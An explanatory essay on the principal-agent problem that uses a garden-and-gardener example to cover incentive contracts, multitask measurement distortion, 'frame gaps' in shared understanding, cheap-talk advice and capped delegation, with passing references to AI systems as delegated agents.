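# The principal-agent problem and cooperative models of delegation

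## Two ways in which delegation can fail

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone else to do a task the way one would want it done. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who may have different aims and who knows things the principal does not. Shareholders depend on managers, clients on lawyers, voters on politicians, and, more recently, software users on programs that act for them. The theory took shape in the early 1970s, and most of it concerns how to reward agents so that they serve the principal's interests by pursuing their own.

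Delegation can also fail when the agent wants exactly what the principal wants, because the two may perceive the situation differently or use words differently. In a cooperative model, the modeller assumes that the agent shares the principal's goal and looks for what can still cause delegation to fail.

### A garden and its gardener

Suppose a woman who travels often hires a man to look after her garden. She is the principal, the party for whom someone does a task, and he is the agent, the party that does it. Neither has to be a person. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe businesses, universities, governments and AI systems as entities that pursue goals, and any of these can take on a task for somebody else.

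A party's utility is a number that is higher for outcomes it likes more. A garden owner's utility rises with the health of her garden and falls with what she pays her gardener, while his rises with his pay and falls with each hour he works in the rain. Their interests conflict where they rank outcomes differently. On a wet day, for example, she would want him to weed, and he would rather go home.

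Private information is whatever one party knows and the other cannot check. The textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) separates hidden action, also called moral hazard, from hidden knowledge, also called adverse selection. Whether the gardener watered the beds on Tuesday is a hidden action, while how many hours the hedge takes him is hidden knowledge. An incentive contract gets around this problem by tying his pay to a performance measure that both parties can see, such as a bonus if the roses flower in June.

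A frame consists of the variables a party can perceive, the actions it can tell apart and the concepts in which it describes them. Suppose the owner of a garden asks her gardener to clear the weeds along the back wall. She doesn't count the foxgloves there as weeds, and has let them seed themselves for years. The gardener thinks a weed is anything nobody planted, so he carefully pulls out every foxglove. Nobody cheated, and a bonus for thoroughness would have made things worse. The difference between their frames is called a frame gap, and it can exist regardless of what either of them wants.

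In Laffont and Martimort's account, incentive problems arise only when objectives conflict and information is private. If the gardener had no private information, the owner could write a contract that controlled him perfectly, and his wish to go home early would do her no harm. Without conflicting objectives, they would still have to get scattered knowledge to the person who needs it. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem in their theory of teams, where all members have the same objective. The case of the foxgloves fits neither description very well, because a complete record of the gardener's hours would not have saved them, and he did not know that he lacked any knowledge.

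### Where the theory came from

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) open *Theory of the Firm* with this remark. The idea that all such relationships deserve one common theory came almost two centuries after Smith. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defined an agency relationship as one in which a party acts for, on behalf of, or as representative of another in some domain of decisions. His examples ranged from employer and employee to the state and the governed.

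Ross was a young economist at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, Mitnick (2006) recounts that he arrived at the same name independently while a doctoral student in political science at the same university, and presented his own paper later in 1973. Ross treated agency as a problem of choosing the right pay. Mitnick was more interested in institutions. He argued that making an agent perfect is usually not worth the effort, so people put up with imperfect agents and build norms, rules and organisations around them. Mitnick has a stake in who came first, though he says that Ross belongs in every first footnote.

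Jensen and Meckling's paper became far better known than either, largely because of its concept of agency cost. They define the agency relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both people maximise their own utility, they argue, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. The agency cost is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the loss that remains after both (the residual loss). In an invented example, a shop owner pays an accountant 3,000 a year to check the till, and the manager pays 1,000 for a bond that would compensate the owner for a theft. The manager's decisions still leave the owner 6,000 worse off than the best decisions would have, so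 the agency cost is 10,000.

Accepting the residual loss can be sensible. According to the University of Pittsburgh, where Mitnick teaches, his family's Jeep went back to the dealer 50 times in one year and never returned with all the work done properly. As long as the remaining faults weren't dangerous, he took the car and drove it with its rattles, because holding out for a perfect repair would have left him without the use of it.

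However, the same sum can have different causes. Jensen and Meckling attribute the divergence to self-interest, but a devoted manager who misunderstood what the owner wanted could produce the same 6,000 in the accounts.

### The ice-cream errand

In the "ice cream cone problem", an agent must choose an ice-cream flavour for a principal without knowing the principal's tastes. People often credit the example to Ross, but it does not appear in his 1973 paper. It comes from Mitnick, who remembers Ross using the phrase in a short conversation between them, perhaps in June 1973, about how hard it is to build a formal model of "acting for" somebody. The attribution rests on one participant's memory, in an account dated more than thirty years later, which is decent evidence for the phrase but rather thin evidence for details such as exactly how Ross would have told the story.

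If the recollection is right, the example is odd for a theory of incentives because it involves no conflict of interest. The friend at the kiosk gains nothing by bringing back the wrong flavour; he just doesn't know which one is wanted. A reward for a correct choice might lead him to phone and ask, but it could not improve his guess. As Mitnick remembers it, Ross thought the problem was essentially insoluble as a pure matter of choice unless the agent learned more about the principal's preferences. Mitnick thought people solve it all the time using social norms and information they pick up indirectly.

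Both friends in the errand example know the list of flavours and mean the same thing by "pistachio", so their frames do not differ and one question is enough to resolve the uncertainty. The garden example is harder because the owner and her gardener mean different things by "weed". If she had asked whether he could recognise a weed, he would have honestly said yes, and she would have been reassured without discovering the difference.

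### One description for both parties

The difference matters because the standard models leave the second kind of trouble out, and they do so at the very start, when the modeller writes down what there is to choose and what can happen. In Ross's model the agent picks an act *a* from a set of feasible acts. The result also depends on the state of the world *θ*, which the agent does not know when he chooses: whether it rains, say. Act and state together produce a payoff *w*(*a*, *θ*), out of which the principal pays a fee *f* that depends on the payoff. With *G* for the agent's utility and *U* for the principal's, each of them tries to make an expected value, an average weighted by probabilities, as large as possible:

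- The agent chooses *a* to maximise the expected value of *G*[*f*(*w*(*a*, *θ*))].
- The principal, foreseeing how the agent will respond to each fee, chooses *f* to maximise the expected value of *U*[*w*(*a*, *θ*) − *f*(*w*(*a*, *θ*))].

Harris and Raviv (1979) point out that in Ross's model incentives diverge only because the two parties have different attitudes to risk; the agent does not dislike work. An investor and her adviser might both want more money but disagree about a gamble because he is more cautious. A well-chosen fee can sometimes remove the disagreement. If the fee makes *U*[*w* − *f*] equal to *aG*[*f*] + *b*, where *a* (here a positive number) and *b* are constants, then principal and agent rank every gamble in the same order, and the agent picks the act the principal prefers. For one family of utility functions, such a fee is also efficient and consists of a fixed sum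 plus a fixed share of the payoff.

The payment rule works only if the acts, the states and the function *w* are the same in both lines above. This shared-model assumption means that both parties know the same list of possible actions, states and outcomes, and interpret the evidence in the same way. They may still have different information. The owner of the garden may not know whether drought or neglect killed the roses, but she knows that both are possible causes, and she and the gardener agree on what counts as a dead rose.

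Ross assumes that the parties agree on how probable each state is, as well as on the list of states. He acknowledges that this simplifies the problem a good deal, and he seems a little uneasy about it. He notes that, for some questions, the whole reason to have an agent is that one side may hold "different (better or finer) information" about the states, and a theorist who leaves that out has to show that he has not left out something essential. A party with finer information distinguishes states that the other treats as one, which is already close to a difference of frame.

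There are still good reasons to assume that the principal and the agent perceive and describe the task in the same way. The principal in the model has to work out how the agent will respond to every possible fee, and she cannot do that without knowing what he is choosing among. A contract can also attach money only to outcomes that both parties recognise. Finally, if both sides share the same perception and language, any loss in the model must come from interests, risk or private information, and the theorist can study those without interference from misunderstandings. But the theorist cannot then use the model to discover that a loss came from the description itself.

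### Settling the goal, conveying it, carrying it out

Principals delegate because the agent has more skill, knowledge or time, and he can only use these if he has some freedom of action. Korinek and Balwit stress that this same freedom causes the damage when agent and principal are misaligned. They divide delegation into three steps: the principal has to identify her goal, she has to convey it to the agent, and the agent has to turn it into the right actions. Their examples involve machines, and in each one delegation fails at a different step.

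Mark chooses too narrow a goal. He builds a recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on a social network, and is dismayed to find that it also makes them more politically polarised. Tim's goal is fine, but his phone misunderstands it. Getting ready for a party at 11 p.m., he tells it to "call Jon", meaning his brother, and it wakes his boss because his brother is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". Ted goes wrong in carrying out his goal. He wants a fair system for screening job applicants, so he removes race from the training data, but the system infers race from names, addresses and schools and reproduces the old bias.

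Phone assistants were cruder in 2022 than they are today, but a human secretary who had never heard of the brother could have made the same mistake on her first morning. None of the three stories involves a machine with an aim of its own that conflicts with what the user wants.

A conflict of interest usually leaves the first two steps intact. The owner knows she wants the beds weeded and has told the gardener, who understood her, but he goes home without doing it. The failure is in carrying out the task. Korinek and Balwit would draw the line slightly differently, because by conveying a goal they mean getting the agent to pursue it, not merely to understand it. Understanding and pursuing a goal may amount to the same thing for a simple program, but a person can understand an employer's wishes completely without sharing them. On their account, incentives are a workaround for a principal who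 has little power to change the agent's dislike of hard work.

A frame gap can cause problems at any step. Tim's "Jon" is a clear example, since the name meant different people to speaker and listener. Mark's problem also looks like a frame gap, because he described his goal in terms that left out his users' politics. Ted's can be read the same way, although Korinek and Balwit attribute it to biased data. He thought of race as one column in a table, but the system was using information about race that was spread across several other columns.

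### Interests and frames in one grid

Interests and frames can vary separately, which gives four combinations. The garden supplies an example of each.

| | Same frame | Different frames |
|---|---|---|
| **Same interests** | The gardener would gladly plant the owner's favourite rose but does not know which it is. He can ask. | He clears "the weeds" and, meaning well, destroys her foxgloves. |
| **Different interests** | He knows what she wants done, goes home at noon and reports a full day. | She sees a yellow lawn. He can tell drought, grubs and fungus apart, and he earns most by treating grubs. |

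The principal finds the cells hard to tell apart, because in each she comes home to a garden that is not as she wanted it. The remedies, however, have little in common. A bonus or a camera may help with the gardener who leaves at noon, but not with the one who pulled up the foxgloves. She needs to walk along the wall with that gardener and point out what she wants. The lawn case needs both kinds of remedy, and there she cannot even list the treatments that the gardener chose not to mention.

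Principals sometimes misjudge why delegation has failed. In an imaginary case from the University of Pittsburgh, a company owner is disappointed with the results of a hired manager, who may be pursuing his own goals, may lack the skill, or may not know what the owner wants. The owner orders all employees back to the office because attendance is easy to see, but this does not address the cause of the poor results.

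The grid covers only the principal and the agent. Rasmusen (2004) observes that in the typical legal case the agent's misbehaviour harms a third party and may not hurt the principal at all, as when a school bus crashes without the principal on board. Korinek and Balwit likewise distinguish whether an AI system serves its operator from whether it serves society.

Among the cases that follow, a worker whose effort nobody can observe and an expert who prefers a somewhat different decision from the one that is best for his client belong at the bottom left of the grid. Colleagues who share a goal but have too few words to describe it belong at the top right, as do artificial agents that perceive the world in different terms from their users. The assistance game, a version of the ice-cream errand, belongs at the top left. In it, the human and the machine receive the same payoff, but only the human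 knows what it depends on. The AI agents of 2026 are harder to place because a misread instruction and a conflicting aim can lead to the same action.

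## Paying for work that cannot be watched

The gardener who goes home at noon and reports a full day is an example of hidden action, the part of principal-agent theory that economists have developed furthest. His employer would like to pay him for his effort, but she can see only the garden, and its condition also depends on rain, slugs and luck.

Some of this theory goes back to a failed planning project at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls touring the company's factories at 23 to collect data for a planning model at headquarters. The people he met wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory's plans funded. He began to worry about gaming, which his later theory addressed. He also concluded that reasonable data would have been very hard to get even if everyone had meant well, because factories whose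 operations were connected often disagreed about the figures.

### Effort, luck and a share of the output

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) sets out the problem in general form. The principal chooses a rule for sharing the output, and the agent then chooses an action that the principal cannot observe. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) gives a simpler version, in which pay rises linearly with output.

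Let *e* be the gardener's effort and *x* the value of what the garden yields. Output is effort plus noise, *x* = *e* + *ε*, where the noise *ε* is zero on average and has variance *s*. The owner sees *x* but neither of its parts. She pays a fixed sum *F* plus a share *b* of the output. Effort costs the gardener *ce*²/2, so each further hour is harder on him than the last. He also dislikes risk, to a degree *r*. If the noise follows the normal bell curve and his utility function is exponential, an uncertain income is worth its average to him, less *r*/2 times its variance. The whole contract is therefore worth

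*F* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²*s*/2

to the gardener. The owner does not mind risk, and on average she keeps (1 − *b*)*e* − *F*.

Two constraints limit what she can offer. Under the participation constraint, the contract must be worth at least as much to him as his next best job, or he will not sign. Under the incentive constraint, the effort she is counting on must be what he would choose for himself after signing, because she cannot enforce anything else. The first best is the result she could reach if she could observe his effort and write it into the contract, which would remove the incentive constraint.

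The best share follows in four steps.

1. An extra unit of effort brings the gardener *b* and costs him *ce*, so he stops at *e* = *b*/*c*. The fixed sum has no influence on this, since he gets it whether he works or not.
2. The fixed sum only moves money from one of them to the other. The owner can set it so that he is just willing to sign, and then she gains most by choosing the *b* that makes their joint surplus, *e* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²*s*/2, as large as possible.
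3. With *b*/*c* in place of *e*, the surplus is *b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²*s*/2. It peaks where its slope is zero, that is, where 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rbs* = 0.
4. Solving for the share gives *b* = 1/(1 + *rcs*).

If *c* = 1, *r* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, the best share is 0.5. He puts in an effort of 0.5, which costs him 0.125, and bearing the risk costs him another 0.125, so the surplus is 0.25. In the first best, he would put in an effort of 1 for a fixed wage, and the surplus would be 0.5. Half of the 0.25 shortfall comes from his lower effort and half from the risk he bears only because she cannot watch him.

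| Share *b* | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A flat wage gets no work out of him, while a full share gets the ideal amount of work but loads him with so much risk that nothing is left to divide. (If his next best job is worth zero, the best fixed sum also happens to be zero, and the two simply split the output in half, as landlords and sharecroppers often do.)

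The formula implies that pay should depend less on results where results depend more on luck. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives (2002)* describes the standard test, which checks whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain environments. Studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have not confirmed the pattern, and some found the reverse. The mathematics is sound, but the formula apparently predicts the strength of incentives in real contracts poorly.

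### Why a straight line

The owner doesn't have to pay a constant share, and the economist James Mirrlees found that in theory she could do much better. If the noise is normally distributed, she can pay a flat wage and threaten a severe penalty if the garden's results fall below a very low threshold. Results that bad are overwhelming evidence of idleness, because they are much less likely when the gardener has worked. By lowering the threshold further and making the penalty harsher, she can get as close as she likes to the first best.

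Holmström calls this example extremely unrealistic because it assumes that the agent chooses his effort once and for all. A salesperson with a monthly target can see how the month is going, and if she has already met the target or has no hope of meeting it, she will try to push the next sale into the following month. A constant commission gives her the same reason to make one more sale on any day. Holmström and Milgrom therefore let the agent adjust his effort as results come in, and found that the best contract is linear in the final total. They attribute this partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which he could use to exploit a more complicated scheme. The result assumes exponential utility and an effort cost equivalent to a sum of money, so it doesn't show that linear pay is always best.

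### Which signals belong in the contract

The owner may be able to observe more than the output. She could ask a neighbour when the gardener's van left, or look at how other gardens in the street are doing. Holmström showed that such an additional signal *y* allows a better contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the output already provides.

The condition can be written with *f*(*x*, *y*; *e*), the probability of seeing output *x* and signal *y* together when the agent's effort is *e*. The signal is worthless if this splits into two factors,

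*f*(*x*, *y*; *e*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *e*),

because *e* then appears only alongside *x*. Once the owner knows the output, the signal no longer helps her to judge how hard he worked. Tying his pay to it would be like tossing a coin over his wages, which adds risk and no incentive. If the probability does not split in this way, some contract that uses *y* makes both of them better off.

In Holmström's own example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before one of the parts he maintains breaks down, but the machine can also stop because of a part he does not control. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was not one of his. By contrast, suppose that good locks make a burglary less likely but do not affect how much the burglar takes. The size of the loss then gives no evidence about the locks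 beyond the fact that a burglary happened, so the best insurance policy has a fixed deductible, to encourage precautions, and covers everything above it.

The signal can be about something other than the agent. Suppose half of the variance in the garden's output comes from the weather, and the neighbours' gardens show exactly how good the weather was. The owner can subtract the weather's effect from the output before she works out the gardener's pay. The variance *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the best share rises to two thirds, and the surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The gardener cannot affect the neighbours' gardens, but using them in his contract makes his pay depend less on luck.

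Even a very noisy signal can be worth using. The owner can make the agent's pay depend on it so slightly that the added risk is negligible next to the improved incentive. Holmström concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides, provided that the information costs nothing to collect and administer, which is a demanding condition. He later added the qualification that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation between them, an effect that a model with one agent and one task leaves out.

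### When the measure leaves something out

The owner can usually measure only part of what she cares about, although we have assumed so far that the output covers all of it. Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" made this problem famous among management scholars and urged organisations to reward the behaviour they wanted.

Suppose the owner values two tasks equally, tending the roses (*e*₁) and improving the soil (*e*₂). The value of the work is *e*₁ + *e*₂, so the weights are (1, 1). She can count the blooms in June, but better soil will not show for years, so her measure has weights (1, 0). Assume the gardener is risk neutral and the count has no noise, so any loss comes from the count leaving out the soil. His cost of effort is (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2.

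If she pays him *b* per unit of the measure, he chooses *e*₁ = *b* and *e*₂ = 0, because work on the soil tires him and earns him nothing. The surplus is *b* − *b*²/2, which peaks at 0.5 when *b* = 1. This is half the first-best surplus of 2 − 1 = 1, which he would produce by putting an effort of 1 into each task. Raising the bonus above 1 lowers the surplus. At *b* = 1.5, he overworks the roses and still neglects the soil, and the surplus falls to 0.375.

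Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. Distortion has a geometric meaning. Draw the weights in the value and the weights in the measure as two arrows, *v* and *m*, and let *θ* be the angle between them. With a risk-neutral agent and the best possible bonus, the share of the first-best surplus that the parties reach is

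cos²*θ* = (*v*·*m*)² / ((*v*·*v*)(*m*·*m*)),

where *v*·*m* means multiplying the weights task by task and adding up. Baker used the cosine itself; Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared it so that it equals a fraction of the surplus. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) the angle is 45 degrees and the fraction is one half. Arrows that point the same way give 1, however long or short they are, and arrows at right angles give 0. Noise reduces the fraction further, to cos²*θ* divided by 1 + *rs*/(*m*·*m*). With the earlier values for risk aversion and noise, only a quarter of the first-best surplus would remain.

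A measure can also include too much. Holmström considers one that gives equal weight to useful work and manipulation, when the principal values only the useful work. The weights are reversed, but the angle is still 45 degrees and half of the surplus is still lost, this time partly because the principal pays for activity that is worth nothing to her. He interprets the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo this way. Tight sales targets led some managers to open accounts that customers did not know about. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and suffered enormous damage to its reputation.

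Budde points out that the angle formula holds only if the tasks are equally hard for the agent and do not affect each other. If work on one task makes the other easier, a distorted measure does less harm. In his example, the cosine alone gives an achievable share of one half, but the correct figure is three quarters.

### The case for a flat wage

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) used the same kind of model to explain why so many people receive a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to focus on the basic skills that standardised tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests do not capture. Both predictions follow from the model when the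 tasks compete for the teacher's time. The principal can then encourage an unmeasured task only by weakening the reward for the measured one.

In the sharpest version of the model, a builder can spend his time on finishing by the agreed date or on things the homeowner cannot measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail. Without some of the unmeasured work, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that the builder likes his work up to a point, so he will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not care how he divides them. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to spend all of his time on meeting the deadline. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, and the homeowner tells him how to divide his hours, even if the builder does not mind risk.

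Fast-food chains seem to fit the pattern. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees, who profit from the long-run value of their restaurant, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. The managers had little to gain from the restaurant's future value, so a strong bonus on this year's sales would have led them to put less effort into protecting it. Other explanations are possible, but such a large difference in incentives between two nearly identical jobs is hard to explain with a theory in which the agent has only one task.

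### A willing gardener with the same results

Suppose the gardener paid by the bloom is replaced by one who wants what the owner wants and is not swayed by money. He subtracts his own tiredness from the value of his work, as she would wish him to. He has heard that she is selling the house in the autumn, and has concluded that she no longer has any use for better soil. He therefore thinks the value of his work is *e*₁ alone, and maximises *e*₁ − (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2 by putting an effort of 1 into the roses and none into the soil.

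In fact she is staying. The surplus is still 0.5 out of a possible 1, and the garden looks the same. The two men differ only in how they respond when she tries to put things right.

| What the owner does | Surplus with the gardener paid by the bloom | Surplus with the willing gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 per unit of the bloom measure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raises the payment to 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the payment at 1 and explains that the soil matters | 0.5 | 1 |
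| Pays a flat wage and explains that the soil matters | 0 | 1 |
| Finds a way to measure the soil and pays 1 for that too | 1 | 0.5, or 1 if he takes the hint |

Paying the willing gardener a bonus for blooms achieves nothing, because he is already doing as much for the roses as he should. Telling him that she is staying is enough to fix the problem. Telling the other man would not help, because he may have known about the soil all along and his contract gives him no reason to care.

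The bottom row of the table is less clear-cut, because contracts also carry information. A willing gardener who finds a new bonus for soil quality in his contract may well infer that the owner is not moving after all. In that case the bonus helps because of what he learns from it, and a bonus of one penny would have worked just as well. But the owner must already have realised that the soil was the problem to write such a clause.

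She cannot tell from one summer's roses which of the two men she has hired. She could explain the purpose of the work and see whether anything changes, but she cannot measure the soil, so it may take years to learn whether the explanation worked. A principal who believes that all bad results come from weak incentives will not try this at all. *On the folly of hoping for A (2008)*, a book chapter that responds to Kerr, makes a related criticism of research on accounting and control. According to the chapter, much of this research had come to treat measurement and reward as sufficient for getting the desired behaviour, and paid less and less attention to the other methods that corporations use. Explaining the purpose of the work is probably one of those methods.

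One sentence is enough here because the gardener knows what improving soil involves and was wrong only about whether it mattered. His case is therefore closer to the ice-cream errand than to the foxgloves. If he had thought that feeding the roses and improving the soil were the same activity, he would have agreed that soil is important and kept scattering rose fertiliser. The loss would then have come from a frame gap, and the explanation would not have prevented it.

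### What the two must already share

The hidden-action contracts work only if a good deal is in place before anyone signs. The general shared-model assumption takes a fairly concrete form in them:

- The owner knows every action open to the gardener, including the ways he could shirk or manipulate the measure.
- Both agree on how likely each result is for each level of effort. Holmström takes this over from Ross in his basic model.
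- They know each other's preferences. If the owner in the first example wrongly thought that the gardener did not mind risk, she would offer him the whole output in return for a fixed rent of 0.5. After effort and risk he would be worse off than with no job, and he would turn her down.
- Both can observe the performance measure, and they count it in the same way. If she counts only open flowers and he counts buds, they have signed different contracts.

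Knowing all this, the principal can predict the agent's hidden effort before he starts work. Holmström himself finds it rather surprising, then, that the best contract rewards and punishes the agent as though she were inferring from the results how hard he had worked.

In an extension of the 1979 model, the agent privately learns something about the difficulty of the task after signing and before he starts. The principal does not know what he learned, but she knows what he could have learned and how likely each possibility was. The rule about informative signals still holds, almost unchanged.

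The gardener who is paid by the bloom needs to know only the payment formula and how tired he is, not what the owner values. This is a strength of incentive contracts, because the principal can get useful work from someone who neither understands nor shares her purpose. But she has to translate that purpose into a measure by herself, and the agent can't tell if she leaves something out. The builder on a flat wage, by contrast, has no bonus to guide him, so he has to understand how the homeowner wants him to divide his time.

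### Taking away the private agenda

One can test whether the theory depends on the agent having his own agenda by removing his private motives from the model and seeing whether the loss disappears.

We can first drop the assumption that the gardener is averse to risk. With *r* = 0 the formula gives *b* = 1, the gardener puts in the ideal effort of 1, and the surplus is 0.5, the first best. In effect he rents the garden for a fixed sum and keeps whatever it yields. Harris and Raviv showed that the owner would then gain nothing by monitoring him. Their interests still conflict, since he dislikes work as much as before and would go home at noon if she bore the resulting loss. The conflict does not reduce the surplus, because under this contract he would bear that loss himself.

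The arrangement works only when the measure covers everything of value. In the example with the roses and the soil, the gardener was already risk neutral, yet half the surplus was lost. Holmström and Milgrom note that their problem can arise without risk aversion if the principal's benefit is too poorly observed for her to transfer it to the agent. The remaining source of the problem is then the agent's private cost of effort.

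If the gardener did not mind effort at all, there would be no limit on how hard the gardener works, so Holmström considers an agent who does not mind effort up to some maximum and cannot exceed it. This agent reaches the first best without any special incentive. Holmström and Milgrom make the same point more generally: if the agent personally gains from the work exactly what the principal gains, the two have the same objective, and the best bonus is zero. Within the theory, the loss therefore arises only when the principal and agent have different objectives. Holmström acknowledges this when he sets up the model, writing that the agent's dislike of effort "creates an inherent difference in objectives".

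The willing gardener has no separate agenda either, but his employer's soil is still poor. Even if he didn't mind any amount of work up to a maximum and had no aversion to risk, the soil would stay poor, because he would happily spend every hour on the roses. He and the gardener who rents illustrate the philosopher Travis LaCroix's view that conflicting values are neither necessary nor sufficient for agency problems.

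The models avoid his kind of mistake with an assumption about how the agent breaks ties. Holmström assumes that an agent who is indifferent between several actions picks the one the principal prefers. He states this in a footnote and uses it to help prove that a best contract exists. Holmström and Milgrom make the same assumption about the builder on a flat wage, who is willing to divide his hours however the homeowner likes. In both models the agent already knows what the principal prefers, or learns it as soon as she tells him.

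## Taking advice from an expert with a different preference

A principal cannot always pay for results. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) gives the example of a regulator who can accept or reject a merger two companies propose but cannot pay them more for a better one. Without payments, a principal can only choose how far to believe the agent and how much to let him decide. The agent's advantage over her in this setting is hidden knowledge rather than hidden action.

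Suppose the garden owner has to set next year's budget. The garden needs between 0 and 10,000 pounds, and only the gardener knows how much. He likes a lusher garden than she does, so he would always like her to spend 1,000 pounds more than it needs, though he won't pocket any of the money.

### Why an exact figure is not credible

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this situation. An expert observes the state of the world *θ* and sends the principal a message. The principal then makes a decision *y* that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the message has no direct effect on either party's payoff and commits neither of them to anything.

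In the most common version, *θ* lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The principal loses (*y* − *θ*)², the square of the distance between her decision and the state. The expert loses (*y* − *θ* − *b*)², so his ideal decision is always higher than hers by the bias *b*. If 1 stands for 10,000 pounds, the gardener's bias is 0.1, and the owner knows this bias.

If she set the budget at whatever figure he gave, he would say 0.6 when the garden needed 0.5, and get the budget he wanted. She can foresee this and subtract 0.1 from whatever he says, but then he will say 0.7. Whatever rule she uses to turn his figures into budgets, he will choose the figure that gives him 0.1 more than the garden needs.

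Vague messages are more robust to exaggeration. If the gardener can only say "low" or "high", the least he can exaggerate is from the low budget to the high one, which may be more than even he wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone, the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. The theorem was correct, but its proof contained incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

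### Two messages, split at 0.3

The budget example has an equilibrium in which the gardener sends one of two messages, "low" when *θ* is below some cut-off *k* and "high" when it is above.

1. After "low", the owner knows only that *θ* lies between 0 and *k*, so her best budget is the average, *k*/2. After "high", it is (1 + *k*)/2.
2. At the cut-off itself, the gardener must be indifferent between the two messages. His ideal budget there, *k* + 0.1, therefore has to lie halfway between the two budgets, at *k*/2 + 0.25.
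3. Solving *k* + 0.1 = *k*/2 + 0.25 gives *k* = 0.3. The two budgets are 0.15 and 0.65, and a gardener who sees *θ* = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each.

An even split would not be stable. The budgets would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a gardener who saw 0.45 would want 0.55. That is closer to 0.75, so he would say "high" instead of "low".

A third message doesn't fit. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) shows that with this kind of bias each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Even if the first of three intervals had no length, the other two would take up 0.4 and 0.8, which is more than the scale's total length of 1. The intervals get longer towards the top because the gardener always wants more money, so his claims are least credible when he says the garden needs a lot.

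The owner's expected squared error is the variance that remains after she hears the message. For an interval of length *L* this variance is *L*²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability *L*, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice she would set a budget of 0.5 every year and her expected squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so advice limited to two vague words reduces it by more than 60%.

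The gardener loses more than she does. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that his loss equals the remaining variance plus *b*², or about 0.041. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, she would make no errors and he would lose only 0.01. He would therefore gladly give up the ability to exaggerate if she could be sure he had done so.

### Handing over the decision

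The owner can instead let the gardener set the budget himself. He then spends *θ* + 0.1 every year. Her error is always 0.1, so her expected squared error is 0.010, about a third of what it is when she keeps control and listens to his advice.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that, quite generally, a principal does better to delegate to an expert than to take his advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. When the expert decides, her only loss comes from his bias. This is much smaller, for a small bias, than the loss from all the information that the bias prevents him from conveying when he only advises. With a bias of 0.01, the expert can send up to seven different messages, but the expected squared error is 0.0033, against 0.0001 if he decides for himself. As the bias *b* shrinks, the loss from advice falls roughly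 in proportion to *b*, while the loss from delegation falls with *b*².

### Freedom up to a limit

Giving the gardener full freedom still wastes some money. When the garden needs the full 10,000 pounds, he spends 11,000, more than the owner would want to spend in any year. She could instead let him spend what he likes up to a limit.

Holmström started this line of work with his 1977 doctoral thesis and *On The Theory of Delegation*. In his model, the principal announces a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks one after seeing the state. He showed that a best set exists. In 1991, Melumad and Shibano found the best set for the uniform case, which is an interval with an upper limit of 1 − *b* as long as *b* is at most one half. Goltsman and colleagues later showed that the principal cannot improve on this rule by adding randomness.

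With a bias of 0.1, the limit is 0.9. As long as *θ* is below 0.8, the gardener spends what he wants and her error is 0.1, as before. Above 0.8, he would like to exceed the limit, so he spends 0.9. She then knows only that *θ* lies between 0.8 and 1, and with that information she would have chosen 0.9 too. The expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.01 from values of *θ* below 0.8 plus about 0.0007 from values above it, or about 0.0087.

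The cap is better than full freedom because it never makes her error larger. When the garden needs between 0.8 and 1, a budget of 0.9 is off by at most 0.1, which is the error she would have had without the cap. With a tighter cap of 0.7, the gardener would be 0.3 short in the years of greatest need, and the expected squared error would rise to about 0.015.

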